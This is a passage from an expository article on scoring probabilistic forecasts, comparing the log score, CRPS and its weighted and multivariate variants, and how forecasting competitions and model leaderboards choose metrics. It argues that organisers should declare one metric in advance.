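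| Normal, mean 500 MW, standard deviation 30 | 560 | 43.6 | 6.3 |
| The same | 650 | 133 | 16.8 |
| The same | 800 | 283 | 54.3 |
| Spread evenly over 440–560 MW | 559 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| The same | 561 | 41.0 | infinite |

The forecasts in the top two rows have the same density at 530 MW and therefore the same log score, although one was a near miss and the other put most of its probability over 100 MW away. The CRPS takes distance into account and gives them clearly different scores. Supporters of the log score see ignoring distance as a virtue, because forecasters are then scored only on the probability they gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the log score is the only differentiable proper score that depends solely on the density at the outcome. Minimizing the log score is also equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models.

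For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the miss and the CRPS only in proportion to it, so one evening can decide a ranking by log score. Suppose demand follows the town's usual distribution on 99 evenings and reaches 800 MW on the hundredth. An entrant who always forecasts the correct standard deviation of 30 MW can expect a mean CRPS of 19.6 MW, against 22.1 MW for a rival who forecasts 60 MW. But the rival has the better log score, 5.26 against 5.32. If the 800 MW was a meter fault, the ranking by log score puts the wrong entrant first. Such faults are common in some public data. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) discarded about 13% of their observations of COVID-19 cases and deaths as anomalies.

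The CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the log score in this example, but it is not robust in the strict sense. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) call a score robust only if it stays bounded however far away the outcome falls, and neither the CRPS nor the log score does. They also show that how heavily the log score penalizes a miss depends on the forecast distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, both scores grow in proportion to the miss. They propose a robust CRPS that caps every distance at a fixed value and remains proper.

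The last two rows show what happens when an outcome falls just outside the range a forecaster considered possible. The CRPS rises by 2 MW, while the log score becomes infinite and makes the entrant's average infinite too, whatever happened on the other evenings. An infinite penalty is defensible if the forecaster meant "impossible", but often the zero density is only a by-product of the format. Ensembles and point forecasts have no density, and a list of quantiles does not determine one. This is a large part of why meteorologists favour the CRPS, and Bosse and colleagues give the same reason for its spread in epidemiology. The difficulty is smaller when people state probabilities for discrete events. Waghmare and Ziegel report that two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, use the log score and the Brier score respectively.

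### When volatile cases dominate the average

Like the MAE, the CRPS is in the units of the data, so the most uncertain cases dominate a plain average. Dividing by each series' naïve error corrects for differences between places, such as the town and a village where demand has a standard deviation of only 3 MW. It does not correct for differences between a calm week and a stormy one in the same place.

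Bolin and Wallin's remedy is the scaled CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the miss relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward entrants for claiming enormous uncertainty, and the logarithm removes that incentive. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and a small error in proportion to the true spread costs the same at every scale. For normal distributions, the increases in expected score are:

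| Forecast spread | CRPS, village | CRPS, town | Scaled CRPS, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 0.14 MW | 1.4 MW | 0.23 |
| Double the true spread | 0.27 MW | 2.7 MW | 0.14 |

The CRPS also penalizes the overly wide forecast more than the overconfident one, while the scaled CRPS does the reverse.

Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, to test whether scale affects which model scores best. They compared the true model with versions that had the wrong variance. The true model scored best considerably less often under the CRPS than under the scaled CRPS or the log score, which performed almost identically. With unlimited data it would score best under all three, but the CRPS needs more observations here to identify it. They also fitted a model to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about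 20 of the segments with the highest expected counts halved the mean CRPS.

The scaled CRPS divides by the forecast's spread, so it cannot score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree. This is a serious drawback for a mixed leaderboard. Equal weight is also not always desirable. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, removing the effect of scale would make each resident of a small county count for more than each resident of a large one.

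Bosse and colleagues take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS. An epidemic grows roughly exponentially, so a forecaster's main task is to predict its growth rate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases a day now and the number grows by 10% a day, continuously compounded, reaching about 4,055 after two weeks. A forecaster who assumed 5% would predict 2,014 and miss by 2,041 cases. One who assumed 15% would predict 8,166 and miss by 4,111. Both growth rates are wrong by 5 percentage points, but the second forecast misses by about twice as many cases. On the log scale, both errors are 0.7.

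The score remains proper because the transformation only redefines what the entrants forecast. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS values afterwards does not work, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it favoured overconfident models. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they first added 1 to every count. With 0.001 instead, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average.

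They tested the method on seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which forecast cases and deaths in 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. The Hub collects quantiles, so they approximated the CRPS with the weighted interval score. Switching to the log scale mostly preserved the order of the models on any single forecast but considerably changed their relative average performance. Models that kept predicting growth after a peak received the largest penalties on the original scale, while missing the start of a new wave mattered more on the log scale. One model that tended to overpredict cases did better relative to the others on the log scale. The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, was first on both scales.

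Both scales are defensible. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier argument that large outbreaks should dominate the average because they matter most for public health, and recommend log-scale scores as a complement. An organiser who declares one primary metric still has to choose one scale. The logarithmic score would avoid this choice, because the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the same on any strictly increasing scale.

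### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. But if evaluators look only at occasions when an extreme event happened, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the earthquake in 2012, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

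In their simulation, each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that varied from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew that mean. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast up by 2.5. Outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, counted as extreme.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
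|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Scoring only the extreme cases ranked the extremist first. More generally, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then proportional to w(y)g(y), where g(y) is the true density. If the town scored forecasts only on evenings when demand exceeded 538 MW, entrants would do best by giving no probability to anything lower. Selecting cases by the forecast, such as all evenings for which an entrant predicted high demand, does not create this incentive.

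It is easy to make the mistake of judging forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether the forecast predicted it. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on such days. Biegert and colleagues point out that two recent comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models scored only the cases in which an extreme occurred, which favours models that predict extremes more often.

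The threshold-weighted CRPS, the last column of the table, puts the weight on the thresholds:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

At each threshold z, the expected squared gap is smallest when F(z) is the true probability. Multiplying the squared gap by a fixed, non-negative weight w(z) doesn't change that, so the weighted score is proper. If w is 1 above 538 MW and 0 below, the score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every forecast value and outcome below 538 MW to 538 MW. Two forecasts that differ only below 538 MW get the same score, so this version is not strictly proper. A smooth weight that is small but positive at low values avoids this. Biegert and colleagues' weighted potential CRPS applies the same idea to point forecasts.

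In the simulation, the weighted score penalizes the extremist's false alarms and correctly ranks that forecaster last. But it barely separates the perfect forecaster, who scores 0.018, from the one who knew nothing about the individual case, who scores 0.019. Such small gaps are hard to avoid when events are rare. If an event has probability p, an honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p − p², and a forecast of zero has an expected score of p. The difference is p², which is 0.0001 for an event that happens on one evening in a hundred.

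Suppose an entrant submits the town's correct distribution, but moves the 1% of probability above 570 MW down to exactly 570 MW, so that the forecast gives higher demand zero probability. This raises the expected CRPS by about 0.0005 MW, from 16.9 MW. On a weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds above 570 MW, the altered forecast is still only about 0.5% worse than the correct one. With the Brier score at 570 MW, the expected difference would take about 1,500 evenings, or four years, to reach the usual level of statistical significance. The log score would be infinite on the first evening that demand exceeded 570 MW.

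Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that this weakness affects proper scores in general. For any distribution, there is another with different tail behavior whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the first. A leaderboard's average score therefore cannot be used to verify that an entrant has forecast the tail correctly.

Weighting also does not necessarily help to detect the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues tested whether the mean scores of two forecasts differed by more than chance would explain. They compared the true distribution, a standard normal, with a heavier-tailed one of the same variance, on samples sized to contain about five outcomes in the tail. Tests based on weighted scores were generally no more powerful than tests based on unweighted ones, and for the most extreme thresholds the test based on the unweighted log score was much more powerful. The difference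 between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test between two fully specified distributions is more powerful than the likelihood-ratio test. The lemma applies only if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which is rarely true of real entrants. The better reason to choose a weighted score is that the user cares more about the thresholds it emphasizes.

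*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the scaled CRPS to extreme value forecasts, so that places with more variable extremes do not dominate the average score.

### Links between days

The CRPS scores one quantity at a time. Suppose demand on each of the next two evenings is equally likely to be 480 or 520 MW. One forecaster thinks the evenings are linked, because a cold spell would affect both, so demand will be high twice or low twice. Another thinks they are independent. Both give the same forecast for each evening, so both get a CRPS of 10 MW per evening whatever happens. But the first forecast implies a 50% chance that demand totals 1,040 MW and the second implies 25%, a difference that matters to an operator who stores fuel for both evenings.

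The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths. It replaces the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two paths, treated as points in space:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The variogram score compares differences between days instead. For every pair of days i and j, it takes the gap between the observed and the expected absolute difference, raised to a chosen power p, and squares it:

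VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

If demand turns out to be 520 MW on both evenings, the scores are as follows, with p = 1 and the single pair counted once:

| Forecast | CRPS per evening | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Independent | 10 | 17.1 | 400 |

The linked forecast does better on both scores, but perfect dependence is easy to detect. Suppose instead that demand on the two evenings is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. An entrant who assumes independence underestimates the standard deviation of the two-day total by 18%, but the expected energy score rises by only 0.9%. Waghmare and Ziegel report that this insensitivity to correlation motivated the variogram score.

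The variogram score depends only on differences between days, so a badly biased forecast, such as one that is 100 MW too high every day, can still get a perfect score. The score is proper but not strictly proper, and the organiser must choose its power and weights. It works best alongside a score that measures errors in the level, such as the CRPS. If users care about one particular total, it is simpler to make that total a forecast target and score it by the CRPS. All of these options require entrants to submit sample paths or forecasts of the total, because separate quantiles for each day contain no information about how the days are related.

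### One threshold, one set of costs

Most users of a forecast have a particular decision to make. For a yes/no event, such as demand exceeding capacity, a user should act when the probability is above some level q, which depends on the relative harm of acting needlessly and failing to act. Gneiting and Raftery describe proper scores for yes/no forecasts as ways of weighting users by their q. The Brier score weights all values equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5, so it emphasizes users who must act on small probabilities. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so it in effect treats every threshold and every q as equally common among users.

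A real operator can differ sharply from that average. Suppose the town must buy capacity in advance, and each megawatt short costs 49 times as much as each megawatt to spare. The cheapest policy is to buy up to the 98% quantile of demand. Three entrants have the right centre but different spreads:

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS (MW) | Capacity bought (MW) | Expected cost (1 = one spare MW) |
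|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | 18.3 | 531 | 150 |
| 30 MW (true) | 16.9 | 562 | 73 |
| 60 MW | 19.7 | 623 | 123 |

The correct forecast is best on both measures, as propriety guarantees. Of the two flawed entrants, the overconfident one has the better CRPS, but its forecasts would cost the town 21% more. The quantile loss at 98% would rank all three by cost, because here it equals the cost divided by 50. For an operator who only needs to know whether demand will exceed a fixed capacity, the Brier score at that capacity is the better choice.

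Some benchmarks build such priorities into the metric. Nguyen and colleagues describe how Context-is-Key, a benchmark of forecasts that use text, scores entrants by a CRPS weighted towards a region of interest, with a penalty for violating stated constraints. This scoring suits a benchmark designed to test whether models use the text. There is less reason to favour particular thresholds or costs on a public leaderboard whose users have many different ones, so the even weighting of the CRPS is a reasonable default there. An organiser who buys forecasts for a single operator should instead declare that operator's own loss function as the metric.

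## Which metrics leaderboards declare, and how much the ranking depends on them

Organisers of forecasting competitions and leaderboards turn metrics into rankings in four ways. Some declare one primary metric and rank by it. Some run separate tracks, typically one for point forecasts and one for distributions, each with its own metric and winner. Some combine several metrics into a composite score. Others publish a table of metrics that readers can sort by any column. The default sort column then determines which system appears at the top when the page opens, so it has much the same effect as a primary metric, but the organiser can change it at any time without rescoring the forecasts.

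### Competitions

Four of six well-known competitions and forecasting projects rank by one proper score. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) covered electricity demand and prices, and wind and solar power. Entrants submitted 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, and the organisers scored them by their average quantile loss. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub compares teams by the weighted interval score and also reports interval coverage. In the AI Weather Quest, which ECMWF launched in 2025, entrants give the probability that a week's temperature, pressure or rainfall will fall into each of five categories. The organisers score these forecasts by the ranked probability score, relative to a climatological forecast. ForecastBench, which tests language models on yes/no questions about future events, uses the Brier score.

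These metrics differ mainly because the entrants submit different things. All four are close relatives of the CRPS.

The other two competitions come from the series organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. M4, held in 2018, ranked point forecasts of 100,000 series by a composite of two metrics:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of the benchmark + MASE / MASE of the benchmark)

OWA stands for overall weighted average, and the benchmark is a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. An entrant that was 10% better than the benchmark on one metric and 10% worse on the other scored 1, the same as the benchmark. Ranking by OWA produced a single winner, but, as with any sum of metrics, the forecast that does best on OWA can differ from the one that does best on either metric alone. M4 ranked prediction intervals separately, by a scaled interval score.

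M5, held in 2020 on Walmart sales data, had two tracks. The accuracy track used a scaled RMSE, weighted by each product's sales value. The organisers chose squared errors because many products sell rarely, and absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero. The uncertainty track used a scaled quantile loss at nine levels, from 0.5% to 99.5%. Entrants therefore knew to report means in the first track and quantiles in the second, and a team that was good only at point forecasts could still win the accuracy track.

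### Time-series leaderboards

Benchmarks for machine-learning models seldom list only one metric. Wen and colleagues list the metrics of twelve benchmarks, including their own LiveHouse-TS. Only two list a single metric. Context-is-Key uses the CRPS, and TS-Arena, which scores live point forecasts, uses MASE. Six list two metrics, and five of those pair a point metric with the CRPS or a close relative. The remaining four list four or five each. These lists do not show which metric determines the ranking, and the leaderboards differ in how they use their metrics.

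Fev-bench has two tracks, one scoring point forecasts with MASE and the other scoring distributions with the scaled quantile loss. Shchur and colleagues cite Kolassa's argument as a reason not to combine conflicting metrics within one task. BOOM, a benchmark of server-monitoring data (Cohen and colleagues, 2025), reports both MASE and CRPS. So does TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 tasks built from datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

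Two live leaderboards combine a point-forecast metric with CRPS. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of GitHub activity, such as the number of new issues or contributions in a software project. It ranks each model by MASE and by CRPS, and orders its results table by the average of the two ranks. LiveHouse-TS compares models in pairs. For each forecast that both models made, a model gets half a point for the lower mean squared error (MSE) and half a point for the lower CRPS.

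The GIFT-Eval leaderboard has changed its default sort. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reported the MAPE and the CRPS for 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, but computed each model's overall rank from the CRPS alone. A later code submission by idevede, *ADD tempo ensemble*, shows both an older version of the leaderboard's code and the version in use in September 2025. The older version sorted the main table by a column called "Rank". The September version placed models whose developers had trained them on the test data below all others, however accurate their forecasts were, and then sorted by MASE rank. Models without this leakage were therefore ordered by a point metric, whereas the original ranking used a score for the whole forecast distribution.

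Replacing the MAPE with MASE as the point metric is defensible, because GIFT-Eval scores the median of each model's distribution, which is the right point forecast for MASE but generally too high for the MAPE. Making MASE the default sort is harder to defend, because a model's default rank then no longer depends on how well it forecasts uncertainty.

The organisers could have chosen almost any other metric just as easily, because each results file on the board holds twelve metrics for each of the 97 combinations, and changing the default sort takes one line of code. Some metrics would put particular models at a disadvantage. In the file for FlowState, a small pretrained model, the squared errors of the mean and median forecasts are identical on many datasets. The file evidently uses one point forecast for both, so if that forecast is the median, sorting by RMSE would penalise FlowState on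 skewed data.

| Competition or leaderboard | What decides the order | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 | Quantile loss at 99 levels | One metric |
| US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Weighted interval score | One metric |
| AI Weather Quest | Ranked probability score, relative to climatology | One metric |
| ForecastBench | Brier score | One metric |
| M5 | Scaled RMSE; scaled quantile loss | Separate tracks |
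| fev-bench | MASE; scaled quantile loss | Separate tracks |
| TIME and BOOM | MASE; CRPS | Side by side, not merged |
| M4 (point forecasts) | Average of sMAPE and MASE ratios | Composite |
| Impermanent | Average of MASE rank and CRPS rank | Composite |
| LiveHouse-TS | Pairwise wins on MSE and CRPS | Composite |
| GIFT-Eval, September 2025 | Test-data leakage, then MASE rank | Panel with a default sort |

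### When the metric can change the order

If every entrant's errors are normal and every entrant reports the right spread, CRPS and MAE rank the entrants in the same order, because each one's expected CRPS is 0.707 times its MAE. MASE also gives this order on any one series. A reversal between MASE and CRPS therefore usually means that some entrants forecast the spread better than others, or that their errors have different shapes.

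For normal forecasts, an entrant whose distributions are half as wide as they should be has an expected CRPS about 8% higher than it would with the correct width. A calibrated rival whose MAE is up to 8% higher than the entrant's will therefore rank below it on MAE but above it on CRPS. If the entrant submits only point forecasts, the rival's MAE can be up to 41% higher and the ranking will still reverse. So if the leading systems all forecast the spread about equally well, the choice between the two metrics should matter little at the top of the table and more among systems that treat uncertainty differently.

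### Leaders and followers on fev-bench

The results of fev-bench fit this expectation. Shchur and colleagues tested 21 models on 100 tasks and ranked them by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. They also give a skill score, which is the average percentage by which a model reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last season's value. Some of the results are:

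| Model | Place by quantile loss | Place by MASE | Skill on quantile loss | Skill on MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 1 | 1 | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TFT (neural network trained on each task) | 9 | 13 | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| PatchTST (the same) | 11 | 14 | 30.1% | 18.4% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 15 | 10 | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 16 | 18 | −26.8% | 2.3% |
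| LightGBM (decision trees) | 17 | 11 | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

The same eight pretrained models take the first eight places in the same order on both metrics, and the last three places are also unchanged. The order changes only among the ten models in between. The rank correlation between the two lists, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.94 for all 21 models but only 0.39 for those ten. The choice of metric therefore matters only for comparisons within this middle group, such as CatBoost against TFT, whose order it reverses.

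The skill scores may explain why the decision-tree methods change rank. Most of the stronger models improve on the seasonal naive forecast much more on the quantile loss than on MASE, because their distributions beat the baseline's by a wider margin than their medians do. CatBoost and LightGBM improve on the baseline by about the same percentage on both metrics, so they seem better at estimating the centre of the distribution than its spread. CatBoost makes the same move, from 15th to 10th, on a 20-task version of the benchmark.

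AutoETS, an automatic version of a standard statistical method, is slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast on MASE, but its average quantile loss is 27% higher. Its win rate is 33% on both metrics, so the higher average loss probably comes from a limited number of tasks on which its distributions were extremely bad. The three tasks on which AutoETS ran out of time are not the cause, because the benchmark gives a failed model the seasonal naive score. The gap between the metrics is larger on BOOM, where AutoETS's MASE is 16% lower than the naive baseline's (a ratio of 0.842) but its CRPS is almost twice as high (a ratio of 1.975).

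Some changes in rank are too small to be meaningful. By skill score, TiRex ranks second on the quantile loss, 0.4 percentage points ahead of TimesFM-2.5 in third. On MASE they swap places, with a gap of 0.2 points. Shchur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models even on the quantile loss alone, so the swap is not evidence that the metrics disagree.

### Larger shifts on other boards

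On Impermanent the baselines move further. Garza and colleagues' results up to 12 February 2026 include these mean ranks among the tested models:

| Model | Mean rank on MASE | Mean rank on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pretrained) | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Moirai 2.0 (pretrained) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| AutoARIMA (statistical) | 7.8 | 5.8 |

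Of the eleven models listed, the seasonal naive forecast ranks fifth on MASE, ahead of every statistical method, but last on CRPS. AutoARIMA rises from ninth on MASE to fifth on CRPS. An organiser would therefore conclude that all the statistical methods are worth using if the declared metric were CRPS, but that none improves on repeating the past if it were MASE. The same four pretrained models lead on both metrics. However, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0 are practically tied on MASE, while TimesFM-2.5 has a clear lead on CRPS.

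Garza and colleagues also compare each model with a forecast of zero for every series. The four pretrained models have a lower median MASE than this forecast, but no listed model has a lower median CRPS. The models' distributions may still be useful, because Garza and colleagues take the median score over the series in each group, and many projects are probably quiet most of the time. For a product that sells one unit on 5% of days and none on the rest, a forecast of zero scores a perfect 0 on 95% of days, while the correct distribution scores 0.0025 on each of those days. The correct distribution has the better mean score, as a proper score guarantees, but that guarantee doesn't cover the median, which is better for the forecast of zero.

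In the original GIFT-Eval results, the choice of metric often changed the winner within a field. Aksu and colleagues reported the best model in each of seven domains:

| Domain | Best by MAPE | Best by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | Chronos (large) | TimesFM |
| Energy | Moirai (large) | Moirai (large) |
| Healthcare | Chronos (large) | Chronos (large) |
| Nature | Chronos (large) | Moirai (large) |
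| Sales | Moirai (base) | TFT |
| Transport | N-BEATS | Moirai (base) |
| Web and cloud operations | PatchTST | PatchTST |

The same model wins on both metrics in only three domains. Some of the winning margins are tiny, such as 0.364 against 0.365 for the CRPS on sales data, so a slightly different set of series might have produced other winners. MAPE is also a poor match for the medians that the benchmark scores, so its rankings can differ more from the CRPS rankings than MASE rankings would. The results are from 2024, and the models have since had successors, but they show how easily the wrong metric could mislead a company choosing a model for one domain.

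On TIME, the same three models lead on both MASE and CRPS. Qiao and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models, and Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex had the lowest scores on each metric. Newer versions of a model also beat their predecessors on both. But Qiao and colleagues found that models tend to forecast a nearly flat line for series that vary a lot, and that these forecasts can still get a competitive MASE and CRPS. In one of their examples, TimesFM-2.5 had a favourable MASE of 0.662 on a stretch of data whose sharp spikes it had failed to predict. A user who needs warning of spikes would have to look at the forecasts or choose a metric that targets spikes.

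### A reversal that is probably not real

The most dramatic changes of order come from LiveHouse-TS. Wen and colleagues tested twelve models on ten live data streams in June 2026 and ranked them by three metrics:

| Model | Place by RMSE | Place by MAPE | Place by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Chronos-2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| TiRex | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Toto-1.0 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

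The detailed results give good reasons to doubt Wen and colleagues' conclusion that TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 forecast the centre well but are poorly calibrated, and that benchmarks with fixed test data fail to reveal this. If the conclusion were right, an organiser's choice of metric could move a model from the top of the leaderboard to near the bottom.

The twelve models fall into two groups. One consists of Moirai 2.0, Toto-1.0, Chronos-Bolt, TabPFN-TS and Sundial. The other consists of Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the four classical baselines. On three of the data streams, the groups have similar percentage errors (given here as fractions) but entirely different CRPS values:

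| Data stream | MAPE, Moirai group | MAPE, Chronos-2 group | CRPS, Moirai group | CRPS, Chronos-2 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 0.008–0.020 | 0.010–0.015 | 0.008–0.018 | 0.099–0.136 |
| Flow of the Potomac River | 0.008–0.010 | 0.007–0.012 | 0.007–0.010 | 0.111–0.172 |
| Temperature in San Francisco | 0.026–0.046 | 0.038–0.067 | 0.026–0.039 | 0.301–0.499 |

Calibration would have to be extremely poor to produce such a gap. On the bitcoin price, Chronos-2 has a MAPE of 0.010 and a CRPS of 0.112. If both were relative to the price and the errors were normal, its distributions would have to be more than 30 times too wide. That is unlikely for a model with the best quantile loss of all 21 models on fev-bench. It is also unlikely that seven models as different as a large neural network and a moving average would all be this badly calibrated on the same three streams.

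The way the software extracts quantiles does not explain the split either, because models that supply their own quantiles are in both groups. LiveHouse-TS uses a model's own quantiles where they exist and computes them from samples for models that produce samples. According to Shchur and colleagues, Toto, TabPFN-TS and Sundial produce samples, while Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt produce quantiles directly, as Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 do.

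Two other explanations are more plausible. The first is a difference in scale. Wen and colleagues describe the CRPS in one appendix as a weighted quantile loss, which divides by the size of the outcomes. In another, they compute it from data normalized by the values the model saw before forecasting. If the two groups' scores came from different versions, they would not be comparable.

The second is that the groups did not forecast the same outcomes. Wen and colleagues measure how much each model's MSE varies from one forecast to the next. For the San Francisco temperature, this figure is between 25.7 and 27.4 for all seven models in the Chronos-2 group and between 0.7 and 3.9 for the other five. Seven such different models would be unlikely to have such similar figures unless they all had very large errors on the same few forecasts, which the other five seem not to have made. Models can join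 LiveHouse-TS at different times, and Wen and colleagues warn that comparing averages over different periods can mislead.

Toto may rank last on RMSE for a separate reason. Its forecasts are samples, and a few extreme draws can pull the mean far off while leaving the median almost unchanged. The software scores the mean forecast by RMSE and the median by MAPE. On the bitcoin price, Toto's MAPE is close to that of TimesFM-2.5, at 0.011 against 0.010, but its RMSE is 1,162 dollars against 485.

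Wen and colleagues' own ranking procedure avoids the problem of unequal periods by comparing two models only on forecasts that both made. Most of the reversal disappears in that ranking. Chronos-2 has the highest average win rate on CRPS (0.634), followed by TiRex (0.615) and Moirai 2.0 (0.546). On MSE, TimesFM-2.5 leads (0.680), followed by TiRex (0.673) and Chronos-2 (0.668). The metric still changes the winner, and TimesFM-2.5 still drops out of the top three on CRPS. But the top three models on MSE are only 0.012 apart, and two of them also take the first two places on CRPS.

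## Why fairness favours a metric declared in advance

When two metrics put different systems first, as MSE and CRPS do on LiveHouse-TS, whoever chooses the metric also chooses the winner. The argument for declaring the metric in advance runs as follows:

1. Different metrics reward different forecasts.
2. Entrants can aim only at a target they know.
3. Someone who chooses the metric after seeing the results can choose it for its winner.
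4. The organiser should therefore publish the metric, and fix it, before anyone makes a forecast.

For point forecasts, the first statement follows from the definitions of the metrics, which is why one belief about a power cut led to three different best reports. The next two are about how people behave, and they support different parts of the conclusion. Entrants need to know what to aim for, so the organiser should publish the metric before they forecast. Someone might also choose a metric to make a particular entrant win, so the metric should be fixed before anyone sees the scores, although fixing it in secret would be enough to prevent this.

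### What entrants need to know

Entrants who know the metric can design their systems for it, while those who don't have to guess, so the ranking depends partly on lucky guesses. *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in forecasting a chaotic system. Its developers used different techniques for different metrics, such as noise removal for one and fitted differential equations for another, and exploited something that one metric did not measure.

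Naming a functional, such as the mean, tells entrants most, but not all, of what they need to know. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that if two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one wins under every metric consistent for the functional. Real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, so the ranking can depend on which consistent metric the organiser uses. The economist Andrew Patton therefore argued in 2015 that organisers should specify the exact loss function. Ehm and colleagues agree that organisers should disclose it whenever they compensate forecasters in some way, and mention that Kaggle contests routinely disclose theirs.

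Entrants who submit distributions depend less on knowing the metric, because an honest distribution has the best expected score under every proper score. But knowing the metric still helps them decide what to work on. For example, a team that knows the organiser will score only the quantiles from 10% to 90% can skip modelling the 99% quantile.

### The chance of finding a favourable metric

Suppose ten systems are equally good, so that each has a 10% chance of coming first on any one metric, and that five metrics are statistically independent. A given system misses first place on all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The probability that it tops at least one is therefore

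1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

An organiser who wanted a particular system to win would have a 41% chance of finding a metric that put it first, compared with 10% if the organiser had declared one metric in advance. On average, about four of the ten systems would rank first on at least one metric. With ten independent metrics, the organiser's chance would be 65%.

These figures are lower for real metrics, which are not independent. On a single series, MAE and MASE always give the same order, and so do MSE and RMSE. Those four and the CRPS therefore amount to at most three different metrics, and the chance falls from 41% to 27%. Such duplicates are easy to overlook. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites a review of 138 biomedical competitions, in three of which the organisers unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

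Most metrics agree partly. A simple way to model this is to suppose that all five share a favourite, which is equally likely to be any of the ten systems. Each metric puts the favourite first with some probability and otherwise picks a winner at random:

| Probability that a metric follows the shared favourite | Chance that a given system tops at least one of five metrics |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
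| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% |

How closely metrics agree in practice varies a great deal. The two metrics on fev-bench had a rank correlation of 0.94. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) ranked forecasting methods for a company's customers by their point forecasts and again by their prediction intervals. For customers who order only occasionally, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

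The calculation also assumes that the systems are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, it will probably win on any metric. Chronos-2 comes first on both of fev-bench's metrics, so its developers could not have gained by choosing between them. This is reassuring because Ansari and Shchur, who led fev-bench, also helped develop Chronos-2.

Organisers can favour a system without meaning to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training AI models by reinforcement learning, describes a comparison in which one method, COMBO, had the best validation accuracy at step 40, while another, GSPO, won by about 67% on the highest reward within the full budget of 100 steps. Both results were true, but they measured different things. *What Broke & Why* warns that researchers who have seen the results may choose whichever metric supports the conclusion they already like.

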